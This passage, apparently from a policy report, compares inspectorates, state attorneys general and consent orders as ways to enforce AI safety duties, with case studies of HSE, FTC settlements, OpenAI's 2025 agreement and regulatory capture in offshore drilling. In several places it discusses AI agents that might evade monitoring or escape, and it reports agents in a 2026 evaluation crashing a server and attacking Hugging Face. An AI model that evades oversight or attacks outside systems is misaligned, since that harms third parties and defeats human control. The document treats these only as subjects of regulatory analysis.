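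HSE's example stops there, but suppose the lathe belongs to a small workshop with no accidents, no earlier warnings and a cooperative owner. The inspector would immediately prohibit use of the lathe. If nobody at the workshop checks the guards, the inspector would also serve an improvement notice requiring a system of checks.

The model also points towards prosecution, although nobody has been hurt. HSE would normally prosecute an extreme failure to meet a clear and well-known standard, and the workshop's good record does not change that. Another strategic factor in favour of prosecution is that it would warn other workshops. If the owner fits a guard the same afternoon and the inspector thinks the two notices are enough, the inspector must explain in writing why HSE should not prosecute, and HSE's *Enforcement decision*, a set of answers for staff, requires the line manager to state whether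 they agree. If the manager prefers prosecution, the file goes to HSE's lawyers and the workshop may still be prosecuted.

### A developer that did not monitor its agents

The same steps give a much less certain result for an AI developer. Suppose that Example AI, the developer in the invented notices, promised in its frontier AI framework to monitor every agent that could reach the internet. An inspector finds that nobody monitored the agents in 14 of Example AI's last 20 training runs. All the runs have finished, and no outside system appears to have been harmed, so there is no immediate danger to prohibit.

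HSE's scale of consequences, like the test for prohibition notices, covers only injury and ill health. An inspector who applied it literally could rate the actual risk as nil and conclude that Example AI was complying with the law. An AI inspectorate would therefore need a new scale. HSE has adapted its model before by writing separate descriptions of consequences for health risks, though it acknowledges that consistent benchmarks are harder to derive for some of those risks than for accidents.

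The likelihood of harm is also difficult to judge. HSE's specialists write guidance for inspectors on particular industries. In one example, people working right beside an unfenced excavation two metres deep face a probable serious injury. Nobody has the evidence to write an equivalent sentence about unmonitored AI agents. One inspector might call serious harm "possible" because of the attack on Hugging Face, while another might call it "remote" because that attack injured nobody.

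The most important missing input is an agreed benchmark risk. A good guard makes contact with the lathe's bar impossible, but nobody knows how much risk remains when a developer monitors its agents well. That depends on how often the monitoring detects misbehaviour and how quickly staff can respond. An inspector who thinks monitoring is reliable will find a wide risk gap at Example AI, which skipped it, but one who thinks capable agents would usually evade monitoring will find hardly any gap and take no action, because the missing safeguard would have reduced the risk very little.

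Even if every inspector agreed that the gap was substantial, their response would depend on the legal status of Example AI's promise. Under a general duty alone, an inspector would have no established standard for monitoring, so they would have to reason from first principles and would send a letter. Under a law like SB 53, which requires developers to comply with their frameworks, the inspector could treat the promise as a defined standard and serve an improvement notice. An inspectorate that had approved the framework in advance, as HSE does with safety cases, could withdraw its approval or order changes directly.

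Suppose a rival also left 14 runs unmonitored but had never promised to monitor them. Under the second of these laws, Example AI would receive a notice and the rival, at most, a letter, though both created the same danger. The inspector would have followed the model correctly and still treated similar cases differently. A legislature could prevent this by requiring monitoring in regulations, or by letting the inspectorate issue a code of practice that applied to both companies.

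An AI inspectorate would also have little evidence for assessing the factors about the company, since no developer has an inspection history. But it would have an advantage over HSE, because it would supervise so few large developers that the same small team could handle every case and remember its earlier decisions.

### Whether the model works

HSE treats its Enforcement Management Model (EMM) as a guide to judgment, so two inspectors can both apply it properly and reach different decisions. HSE's *Discussing enforcement decisions in particular cases* (2002) advises inspectors on how to respond when somebody uses the model to challenge them. It describes the EMM as a framework that helps inspectors exercise judgment, and says it is crucial that their discretion "is not fettered" by forcing every decision into it. HSE's current web page likewise calls the model a guide and "not a strict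 set of rules".

A company cannot easily check how an inspector applied the model. HSE's 2002 advice to inspectors is to explain what action they are taking and why, but to resist requests to discuss each step. HSE treats the completed form as legally privileged and does not disclose it. A company can appeal against a notice, but the tribunal decides whether there was a breach or a danger, not whether a competitor received only a letter for a similar problem.

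Managers do not see a record of every decision either. HSE's older guidance requires a written record for fatal accidents, major incidents, prosecutions and completed incident investigations. After a routine inspection, the inspector usually needs to complete the form only if a manager asks for it or the proposed action departs from the model. HSE also forbids staff to complete the form to fit a decision they have already made, which suggests that it saw a risk of this happening.

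HSE-funded research on its enforcement policy, *Evaluation of EPS and enforcement action*, drew on surveys of inspectors and companies, interviews and focus groups with workers. These methods can show how people experience enforcement, but directly testing consistency would mean giving many inspectors the same case, not letting them confer, and comparing their decisions. HSE's guidance on the model does not mention such a test.

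The evidence is better for the lawyers who decide on HSE's prosecutions. HMCPSI found in 2025 that they had properly applied the code for prosecutors in 19 of the 20 cases they charged and in all six they closed without charge. HSE's review in November 2024 had found inconsistent approaches to closing cases, and HMCPSI credits the work that followed with improving decisions. The lawyers still differed on smaller matters, such as whether to reject files because inspectors had not signed their statements. The sample of 26 files is small and does not cover how inspectors choose between a notice and a letter.

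The most critical official finding concerns local councils, which inspect most shops, offices and hotels, while HSE inspects factories, farms and building sites. Council inspectors must follow the same enforcement policy as HSE. *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), an independent review for the government, found "real inconsistency" among more than 380 councils, some of which gave health and safety a lower priority than food safety. Councils were making about 196,000 visits a year, compared with HSE's 33,000 proactive visits, although the premises they inspected were generally less dangerous. A low-risk shop could therefore get an inspection while a riskier factory did not.

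Löfstedt recommended giving HSE the power to direct all council enforcement. Ministers instead chose a shared code, HSE's *National Local Authority Enforcement Code*, and Local Government Lawyer observed at the time that they seemed to be avoiding the full recommendation. HSE also publishes annual enforcement figures for each council so that councils can compare themselves with each other. Not everyone wanted to centralise enforcement. According to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, an all-party parliamentary group thought the existing arrangements probably worked quite well in many respects.

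Löfstedt's finding shows that a common policy cannot make hundreds of separately managed bodies enforce the law alike. It does not prove that the EMM fails, because inspectors apply the model only after they have found something, not when deciding whom to visit. WorkSafe New Zealand evidently found the approach useful, since it based its own decision model on HSE's, but that does not measure consistency.

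HSE's main advantage is probably that its inspectors share managers, training and guidance. Attorneys general differ from HSE both in being lawyers and in being divided among fifty states. If every American state created its own AI inspectorate, the inspectorates would probably disagree with each other much as British councils do.

### Fifty attorneys general

Attorneys general have no common policy. No national body can instruct them, and each has their own budget and enforces their own state's laws. They generally do not publish criteria for choosing civil cases. In his complaint against OpenAI, Rob Bonta explains at length what the company allegedly did wrong, but he does not have to explain why he has not sued Google, Anthropic or Meta over their own incidents.

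HSE publishes its method but not the reasoning recorded on its form in a particular case, whereas an attorney general publishes a detailed case against the defendant but no method for choosing defendants. OpenAI would struggle to use the lack of a method as a legal defence. American courts seldom dismiss a suit because others did the same thing, unless the defendant can prove that the state singled it out for an improper reason, such as its speech.

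Enforcement can vary even within one state. In California, district attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though not under SB 53.

State laws differ too. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law and $10,000 per wilful violation under Arizona's consumer fraud law. Texas brought its facial recognition suit against Meta under a biometric data law of a kind most states lack. Most attorneys general outside California and New York would have to bring a frontier AI case under general consumer protection or nuisance law.

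Google's settlements over location tracking show how much outcomes can differ. The states all accused Google of misleading users about when it recorded their location. Amounts per resident are based on 2020 census populations.

| Who settled with Google | Announced | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | October 2022 | $85 million | $11.90 |
| 40 states together | November 2022 | $391.5 million | $1.70 |
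| Indiana | December 2022 | $20 million | $2.90 |
| District of Columbia | December 2022 | $9.5 million | $13.80 |
| Washington | May 2023 | $39.9 million | $5.20 |
| California | September 2023 | $93 million | $2.40 |
| Texas | May 2025 | $1.375 billion, including other privacy claims | $47.20 |

Arizona obtained about seven times as much per resident as the 40 states that settled a month later. The difference may be fair, since Arizona had already spent more than two years in court and a state that is ready for trial can demand more. Texas's figure is not directly comparable because it covers other claims. But neither Google nor its users could have predicted these amounts from what the company did, and no attorney general had to justify the difference.

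### Multistate investigations

The 40 states in the second row had investigated Google together, led by Oregon and Nebraska. In a typical multistate investigation, a few offices do most of the investigating. They share documents under a confidentiality agreement, question the company and negotiate for the whole group. Each attorney general then decides whether to accept the result. Small offices get expertise they could not afford on their own, and the company has one main negotiation instead of dozens.

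A joint lawsuit by several attorneys general makes outcomes more consistent among the states that join, but it does not bind the others. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court over alleged harm to young users, while nine other attorneys general brought their own cases.

The states have been less coordinated over the Hugging Face attack, with Iowa's coalition, Alabama and California each pursuing OpenAI separately. Party politics may explain some of this, but the offices also have different laws and resources. OpenAI could end up under several court orders about the same monitoring system, and it would then have to satisfy the strictest one or persuade a judge that they conflict.

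Attorneys general might coordinate better on AI than they did in the Google settlements, because there are few large developers and the technical evidence about them is the same in every state. A group of attorneys general could hire one team of evaluators and agree in advance on what counts as adequate monitoring. That would give them something like HSE's guidance, although any of them could leave the group.

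### Experiment and precedent

Defenders of state enforcement argue that variation is useful. In 1932, US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described the states as laboratories that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The argument has some force for AI because nobody yet knows which legal tools work. If Alabama's subpoena produces better evidence than Iowa's letter, other states can use subpoenas too.

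It is hard to test AI safeguards by comparing states, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California forces OpenAI to monitor its agents better, people in Alabama will benefit too, so researchers would have no unaffected state for comparison.

A second argument is that lawsuits produce public rulings from which every company can learn what the law requires. An HSE notice records one inspector's opinion about one company and does not bind the next inspector. Notices rarely lead to a precedent like the Supreme Court's ruling in the Chevron case, because most companies comply without appealing.

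But lawsuits create fewer precedents than this argument implies. A ruling by the San Francisco trial court in the OpenAI case would not bind any other judge. A published appeal decision would bind trial courts in California, but courts in other states could disagree. Oklahoma's supreme court, for example, took a narrower view of public nuisance than California's courts had. If the parties settle, the court may never rule on the law.

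An inspectorate can spread what it learns more quickly than attorneys general can by issuing guidance to every inspector and developer, but the guidance might be wrong. If an inspectorate decided too early that a certain kind of monitoring was adequate, it would consistently approve developers whose agents could evade that monitoring. If several attorneys general enforced the duties instead, one might hire a sceptical expert and challenge the accepted view in court. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by publishing its benchmarks, inviting outside researchers to look for flaws in them, and revising them after each serious incident.

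## Settlements and consent orders

If California's suit against OpenAI follows the usual course, the parties will settle before a judge decides it. The arithmetic of litigation explains why. Suppose, in an invented case, that a state seeks $100 million, that both sides put its chance of winning at 60%, and that a trial would cost each of them $10 million. In millions of dollars, the company's expected loss from a trial and the state's expected gain are

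0.6 × 100 + 10 = 70 and 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Any payment between $50 million and $70 million therefore leaves both sides better off than a trial. If the company thought the state had only a 30% chance of winning, it would expect to lose $40 million at trial and would refuse to pay $50 million. The state could still accept a smaller payment in return for changes in the company's conduct. For example, the company could promise to install a monitoring system it had already planned, at little extra expense, and the state may value that more than cash.

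Companies usually settle without admitting wrongdoing, which gives private plaintiffs less to use against them. The government avoids the risk of a ruling that narrows its powers, and it can obtain terms that no judge would have imposed. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a settlement entered as a court order may go further than the court could have gone after a trial.

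### How a settlement keeps regulating

A consent order is a settlement entered as a binding order, in which the company accepts continuing obligations. It typically forbids the conduct alleged in the complaint, requires a programme to prevent a repeat, and requires the company to report to the enforcer. Some orders also require the company to pay for an outside assessor. Privacy orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, usually last 20 years.

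The consequences of breaching a settlement depend on its legal form. If a judge entered it as an order, the judge can punish the company for contempt. The FTC can also issue its own orders and seek a civil penalty for each violation. Many states instead accept a signed "assurance", and a breach becomes evidence against the company in a new suit. An ordinary contract gives the state even less enforcement power, because the state has to win a contract case before a court will order the company to do anything.

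### The FTC's privacy settlements

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that such settlements can add up to a body of law. The FTC enforces a very short rule against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and its procedure for writing detailed regulations is slow. From the late 1990s it brought roughly 170 privacy cases instead. Nearly all of them settled, so judges said almost nothing about what the rule meant. But the FTC published each complaint and order, and generally stayed consistent with its earlier ones. Companies' lawyers studied these documents like court decisions and advised clients who had never dealt with the FTC to follow them.

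The rules also came to cover more conduct. The early cases concerned broken promises. In 2002 the drug company Eli Lilly settled after an employee's email exposed the addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders from its Prozac website, which had promised confidentiality. By 2005 the FTC was pursuing the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club for poor data security as an unfair practice, without relying on a promise. The FTC made this change without a new statute. The change parallels the difference between SB 53, which holds developers to their own frameworks, and SB 1047, which included a duty of reasonable care.

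Courts have accepted only part of this account. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court thought the FTC's published complaints could have warned the company that its security was inadequate. The court found consent orders of little use as warnings, because companies admit no liability in them and the orders mostly list what one company must do in future. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory. The order required a "reasonable" security programme, and the court could not tell what would violate it. LabMD had challenged its order in court, but most companies sign such wording without doing so.

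The FTC may soon apply this method to AI. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

### Facebook's two orders

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now called Meta, of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it or making it public. The order that became final in August 2012 barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years for 20 years. It paid no fine, because the FTC could not impose one for a first violation of its general rule. Google had accepted a similar programme and assessments in 2011, so these terms were already spreading from one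 settlement to the next, as Solove and Hartzog describe.

According to the FTC's later complaint, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. The notice had told users that apps used by their friends could collect their information, and the apps kept collecting it after the notice was removed. About 270,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz, and its developer obtained data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, but the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. Journalists revealed the scale of the affair to the public in 2018.

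In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and accepted a much stricter order. The order created a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy. It also required the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally, which exposed him to penalties for a false certification. The FTC could remove assessors, who had to do their own testing rather than rely mainly on what managers told them.

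The FTC approved its settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it did not change the business model that rewarded Facebook for collecting data. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had also breached the new order, citing gaps that the assessor had found in the company's privacy programme. It proposed to tighten the order again, and Meta contested both the allegation and the proposal.

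The first order failed to stop the conduct it addressed, and more than six years passed between the start of the alleged breach and the penalty. But the order made the penalty possible, because without an order to breach, Facebook would again have faced no fine. The changes to the assessor's role also suggest that the FTC learned from PwC's mistake.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to transfer its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, that the nonprofit would not control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, quotes OpenAI as saying the nonprofit would instead pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

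The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could challenge this plan in court. Neither needed an AI safety statute to do so, and SB 53 was not yet in force. California's attorney general supervises charities and protects their assets. Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. During talks with OpenAI, the two attorneys general said that its charitable mission required AI to be deployed safely, and that this would be "required and enforced by our respective offices", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

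OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings announced a day later that she would not object either, on largely the same terms.

Under these terms the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety actions, and send the contract to California. The committee's chair, the computer scientist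 Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

California's attorney general has several ways to monitor the company and the Foundation. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year.

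These terms protect the nonprofit's control in much more detail than they protect the public from a dangerous model. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, so the clause would not cover the cost of testing a model. The terms do not define "safety and security issues", name an outside safety assessor, or oblige OpenAI to report an escaped agent.

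The memorandum is also a contract, not a consent order. It has no end date, and both sides must agree in writing to end it, which makes it more durable than a 20-year order. But it sets no penalty, and if OpenAI broke a term, the attorney general would have to win the dispute in San Francisco Superior Court.

### A year under the agreement

Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from critics. Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's record term by term in September, and the *OpenAI Report Card* did so less formally after a year.

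| Term | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice |
| A contract gives the committee a right of approval | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline |
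| The company supplies the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs | By September 2026 there was no public sign of staff dedicated to safety oversight |
| The company reports publicly every year on its progress towards the mission | It had published nothing by September 2026, with the first report due about a month later |
| Managers and directors meet the attorney general's office | The dates and content of the meetings are not public |

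Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is some evidence that it now does. He said the committee had also delayed other models by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. He did not establish which risks prompted the delays, so it is hard to tell whether the committee found serious dangers or only incomplete paperwork.

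The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that it did not have to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. The committee's express power to halt covers releases, and these models were still in testing. It could presumably have demanded safeguards for the tests too, but only if someone had told it about them.

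Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. That goes further than the evidence, since directors can consider only the mission and still misjudge a danger. Its concern about staff is better founded. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with one of the campaign's lawyers, describes the committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. The memorandum obliges the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires to support its mission, which is looser than the *OpenAI Report Card*'s reading that the Foundation must staff the committee properly. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is required, the Foundation's board decides. All but two of that board's members are also directors of the company, so it may hesitate to demand more.

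The regular meetings had evidently not given either state enough information about what went wrong in July, so both used their ordinary powers. California served a subpoena and then sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, as the memorandum leaves it free to do. Baker (2026) reported in November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served its own subpoena.

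On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This fills the largest gap in the 2025 terms, but OpenAI chose the assessors, and the memorandum does not require it to keep them. A consent order in the California case could make the arrangement compulsory and let the state reject an assessor, as the FTC can at Facebook.

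### Smaller state settlements

In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the settlement the first of its kind. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that the system almost never invented something dangerous. Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing.

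The company signed a five-year assurance. If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the claim. It must tell customers what data it used to train its products, what the products' known limits are, and how their use or misuse could harm patients. It must also answer the attorney general's questions about compliance within 30 days. The assurance sets no minimum accuracy for the software, so hospitals have more information about the product but must still judge for themselves whether it is accurate enough.

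A Massachusetts settlement of July 2025 goes further into how a company builds its models. Earnest, a student lender that used its own AI models to decide applications, paid $2.5 million over allegations that it had not tested them for discrimination. It agreed to write policies for its models, set up a team to oversee them, test them regularly for unfair results and report to the attorney general. Lawyers could draft those duties fairly easily because lenders and courts have argued for decades over how to measure discrimination in lending, but no comparable body of work exists for containing AI agents.

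A settlement also requires a solvent company. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, is in bankruptcy. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing, not yet binding on anyone, in which a group of states asks for protections for children as part of the bankruptcy.

### What private negotiation leaves out

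The people a settlement is meant to protect seldom have a say in it. OpenAI and the two states negotiated in private, and the public saw the terms once they were final. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence. A public consultation might have forced the settlement to address that question. A state could fix this by following the FTC, which normally publishes its proposed consent orders for 30 days of comment before making them final.

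A harder problem to fix is that a settlement binds only one company. OpenAI's directors must put the mission before profit on safety matters, and a committee outside the company can stop a release. Google and Meta face neither constraint, though their models may be as dangerous. The attorneys general could not easily have extended the terms to those companies, because they had leverage only through OpenAI's history as a charity and its need for approval. They would not have the same leverage over Anthropic, which has been a public benefit corporation from the start.

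The memorandum also shows that lawyers drafted it. It has a long paragraph on classes of shares but only one sentence on reducing risks to "teens and others". The attorneys general took advice from a bank on whether the Foundation was getting a fair price. The terms show no sign that they took similar advice on how to contain an AI agent.

Supporters can answer that negotiation produces terms fitted to the company. A general statute would not have given Kolter the right to attend OpenAI's board meetings, and that right may matter more than many pages of rules. Speed is a weaker defence, because settlements are faster than trials but much slower than an inspector's notice. Delaware's review took over a year, and the second Facebook order came 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

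Judges are supposed to protect the public when they turn a settlement into a court order, but they tend to defer to the government that negotiated it. In April 2020, a federal judge approved Facebook's 2019 settlement despite writing that the allegations raised doubts about the adequacy of the law. Court supervision is more useful after approval, when a judge can punish a breach without a new lawsuit, which is not possible under OpenAI's memorandum.

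### How an inspectorate writes rules for everyone

HSE also sets detailed standards under a broad duty, but without negotiating with the company at fault. When inspectors keep finding the same failing, or researchers identify a new danger, HSE's specialists can publish guidance or a safety alert for a whole industry. To give the standard legal weight, HSE can make it an Approved Code of Practice after the consultation required by the 1974 Act.

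HSE took the shorter route with welding fumes. In February 2019 it issued an alert that it would no longer accept any welding without suitable controls, and that general ventilation was not enough for indoor work. The change was prompted by new medical evidence that fumes from all types of welding can cause lung cancer, not by a run of inspections, but inspectors could apply it at once in every workshop in Britain. When they visited Samson Containers five years later, they did not have to negotiate over whether welders needed fume extraction.

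A lawyer working from FTC settlements has to infer the rule from what other companies agreed to, and some may have agreed only to avoid a trial. HSE states the rule and the reason for it. An attorney general can also publish guidance, and Rob Bonta issued two advisories in January 2025 on how existing California law applies to AI. Unlike a British code, they explain the law without changing who must prove what. Bonta's office also lacks routine findings that would show which safeguards fail most often, because it looks inside a developer only after something has gone wrong.

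## Regulatory capture and Deepwater Horizon

Inspectors learn which safeguards fail because they visit the same companies year after year and ask the engineers how things work. That familiarity can also make them lenient. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. A company cares far more about a rule that affects it than any member of the public does. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $5 to each of 200 million people. Its benefits would total $1 billion, twice its cost. But each company would have reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would write a letter supporting it for the sake of $5.

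An industry can capture its regulator without bribery. The regulator may also have the job of promoting the industry or collecting money from it, and may understand the technology only through the companies' engineers. Its inspectors may come from the industry or hope to work there, and may accept gifts from old friends. If the legislature underfunds it, the regulator has to take the companies' word for things it would otherwise check.

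Leniency alone is weak evidence of capture, because a regulator may lack legal powers or honestly think a rule too expensive. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that anyone alleging capture should show that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, was vulnerable to capture in all of these ways. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and inspected offshore platforms for safety. On 20 April 2010, workers finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico lost control of it. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

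President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It concluded in January 2011 that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often pushed MMS to put development ahead of safety. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

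MMS also depended on the industry for its rules. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's full report, describes how Interior turned standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API) into federal regulations. API had technical expertise, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that API's proposed standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already manage. Interior had no meaningful rules on testing the cement that seals a well, or on the pressure test that checks whether the seal holds. The cement at Macondo had repeatedly failed laboratory tests by Halliburton, the contractor that supplied it.

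The best evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense is the industry's success in delaying a rule that MMS wanted. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require every company to run a documented safety management system. API opposed the requirement for years, and Interior adopted it only in September 2010, after the disaster. MMS officials kept proposing the rule, so evidently not all of them had accepted the industry's view. The pressure still worked, partly because the companies could appeal to Congress and to the political appointees above those officials.

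The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board, made up of three senior Interior officials, found in its *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with five for 23 on the Pacific coast. The minerals staff had shrunk by 36% since 1983, while offshore oil production had almost tripled. New inspectors took no standard course or exam, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. One new inspector issued several violation notices on his first day offshore, and the company complained about his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office. Another arrived at a platform to find that the operator had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer.

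Fines were of little help to these inspectors because the maximum was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent at least $500,000 a day running a facility. The board judged that an order to shut down equipment was often the inspectors' most effective tool.

Gifts from oil companies drew the most publicity. Interior's inspector general, Earl Devaney, investigated a programme that took the government's royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. His *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees* reports that about a third of the programme's staff accepted such gifts between 2002 and 2006, two of them on at least 135 occasions. These employees sold oil and did not inspect platforms, so the scandal provides little evidence about safety enforcement.

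A later report on safety inspectors, *Island Operating Company, et al.* (Kendall, 2010), found that staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted lunches, entry to shooting contests and, in two cases, a trip on a private plane to a college football game. One inspector wrote in an email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". Another inspected a company's platforms four times in 2008 while negotiating a job there. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. Most of the gifts predated 2007, when MMS dismissed a supervisor for accepting one. Kendall worried most about how easily people moved between industry and government, in a region where inspectors and oil workers had often known one another since childhood.

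None of this proves that capture caused the blowout. The commission blamed mistakes by BP, Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. MMS had approved one of the nine decisions that the commission listed as increasing the risk. A well-staffed and independent regulator might have missed the same errors, though it would have been more likely to require tests of the cement.

### Splitting the agency and reuniting it

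A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). By October 2011, one bureau leased the seabed, another enforced safety, and a separate office collected the revenue.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in July 2012 that the Interior Department had completed the reorganisation but still faced challenges in carrying out its new requirements. In 2016 GAO reported that the safety bureau was still using policies from before the disaster for investigations and environmental compliance. Dividing the agency had given safety its own management, but the bureau still needed better procedures and staff trained to follow them.

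The National Commission had gone further than a split, recommending an independent safety agency inside Interior with its own statute and a technically qualified director serving a fixed term of five or six years. Industry fees would fund the agency, and it would pay engineers on the same scale as the nuclear regulator. The commission also asked for legislation to make the split permanent, since a later secretary could merge two bureaus that had been created only by order.

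*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported in July that the Department of the Interior had reunited its offshore leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* gives better coordination and less duplication as reasons. These benefits are real, because companies had been dealing with two bureaus over one project. Democrats in Congress asked GAO to examine whether the merger was collapsing the "firewall" between development and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. The administration also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by 20%.

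Other links with industry had outlasted the division. A June rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (Federal Register, 2026), added 23 standards from API and similar bodies to the regulations and updated 40 more. In August the merged agency's acting director announced a move to Halliburton, according to *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026). The move shows that a senior official's next employer can be a company with a large stake in the agency's decisions, though it is not evidence of misconduct.

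### Britain after Piper Alpha

When the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988, Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for enforcing offshore safety as well as licensing oil fields and encouraging production. In 1980, a government committee had decided against transferring the safety work to HSE, though the committee's two trade union members dissented.

One of the department's inspectors visited Piper Alpha the month before the explosion but did not detect the serious weaknesses in its permit system, which was supposed to stop workers from starting equipment that others were repairing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the department's inspections superficial and its inspectorate understaffed. He recommended moving the work to HSE, mainly because he preferred HSE's approach to regulation, and the government made the move in April 1991. The law requiring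 safety cases followed in 1992.

The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both. The inherent danger of offshore work therefore does not explain the difference. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of separating safety oversight from oil development, because Britain changed the enforcer and the legal duty at almost the same time and hired more inspectors as well. Norway casts doubt on whether separation is essential, because a single directorate there oversaw both safety and oil field development until 2004, and in the 1980s it had introduced duties broadly like Britain's.

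The two disasters suggest that a regulator that must also bring in revenue or increase production will face pressure to go easy on safety, and that separating these roles removes that pressure from its managers. Separation does not provide expertise, money or better rules, and how much it improves safety by itself is unknown.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

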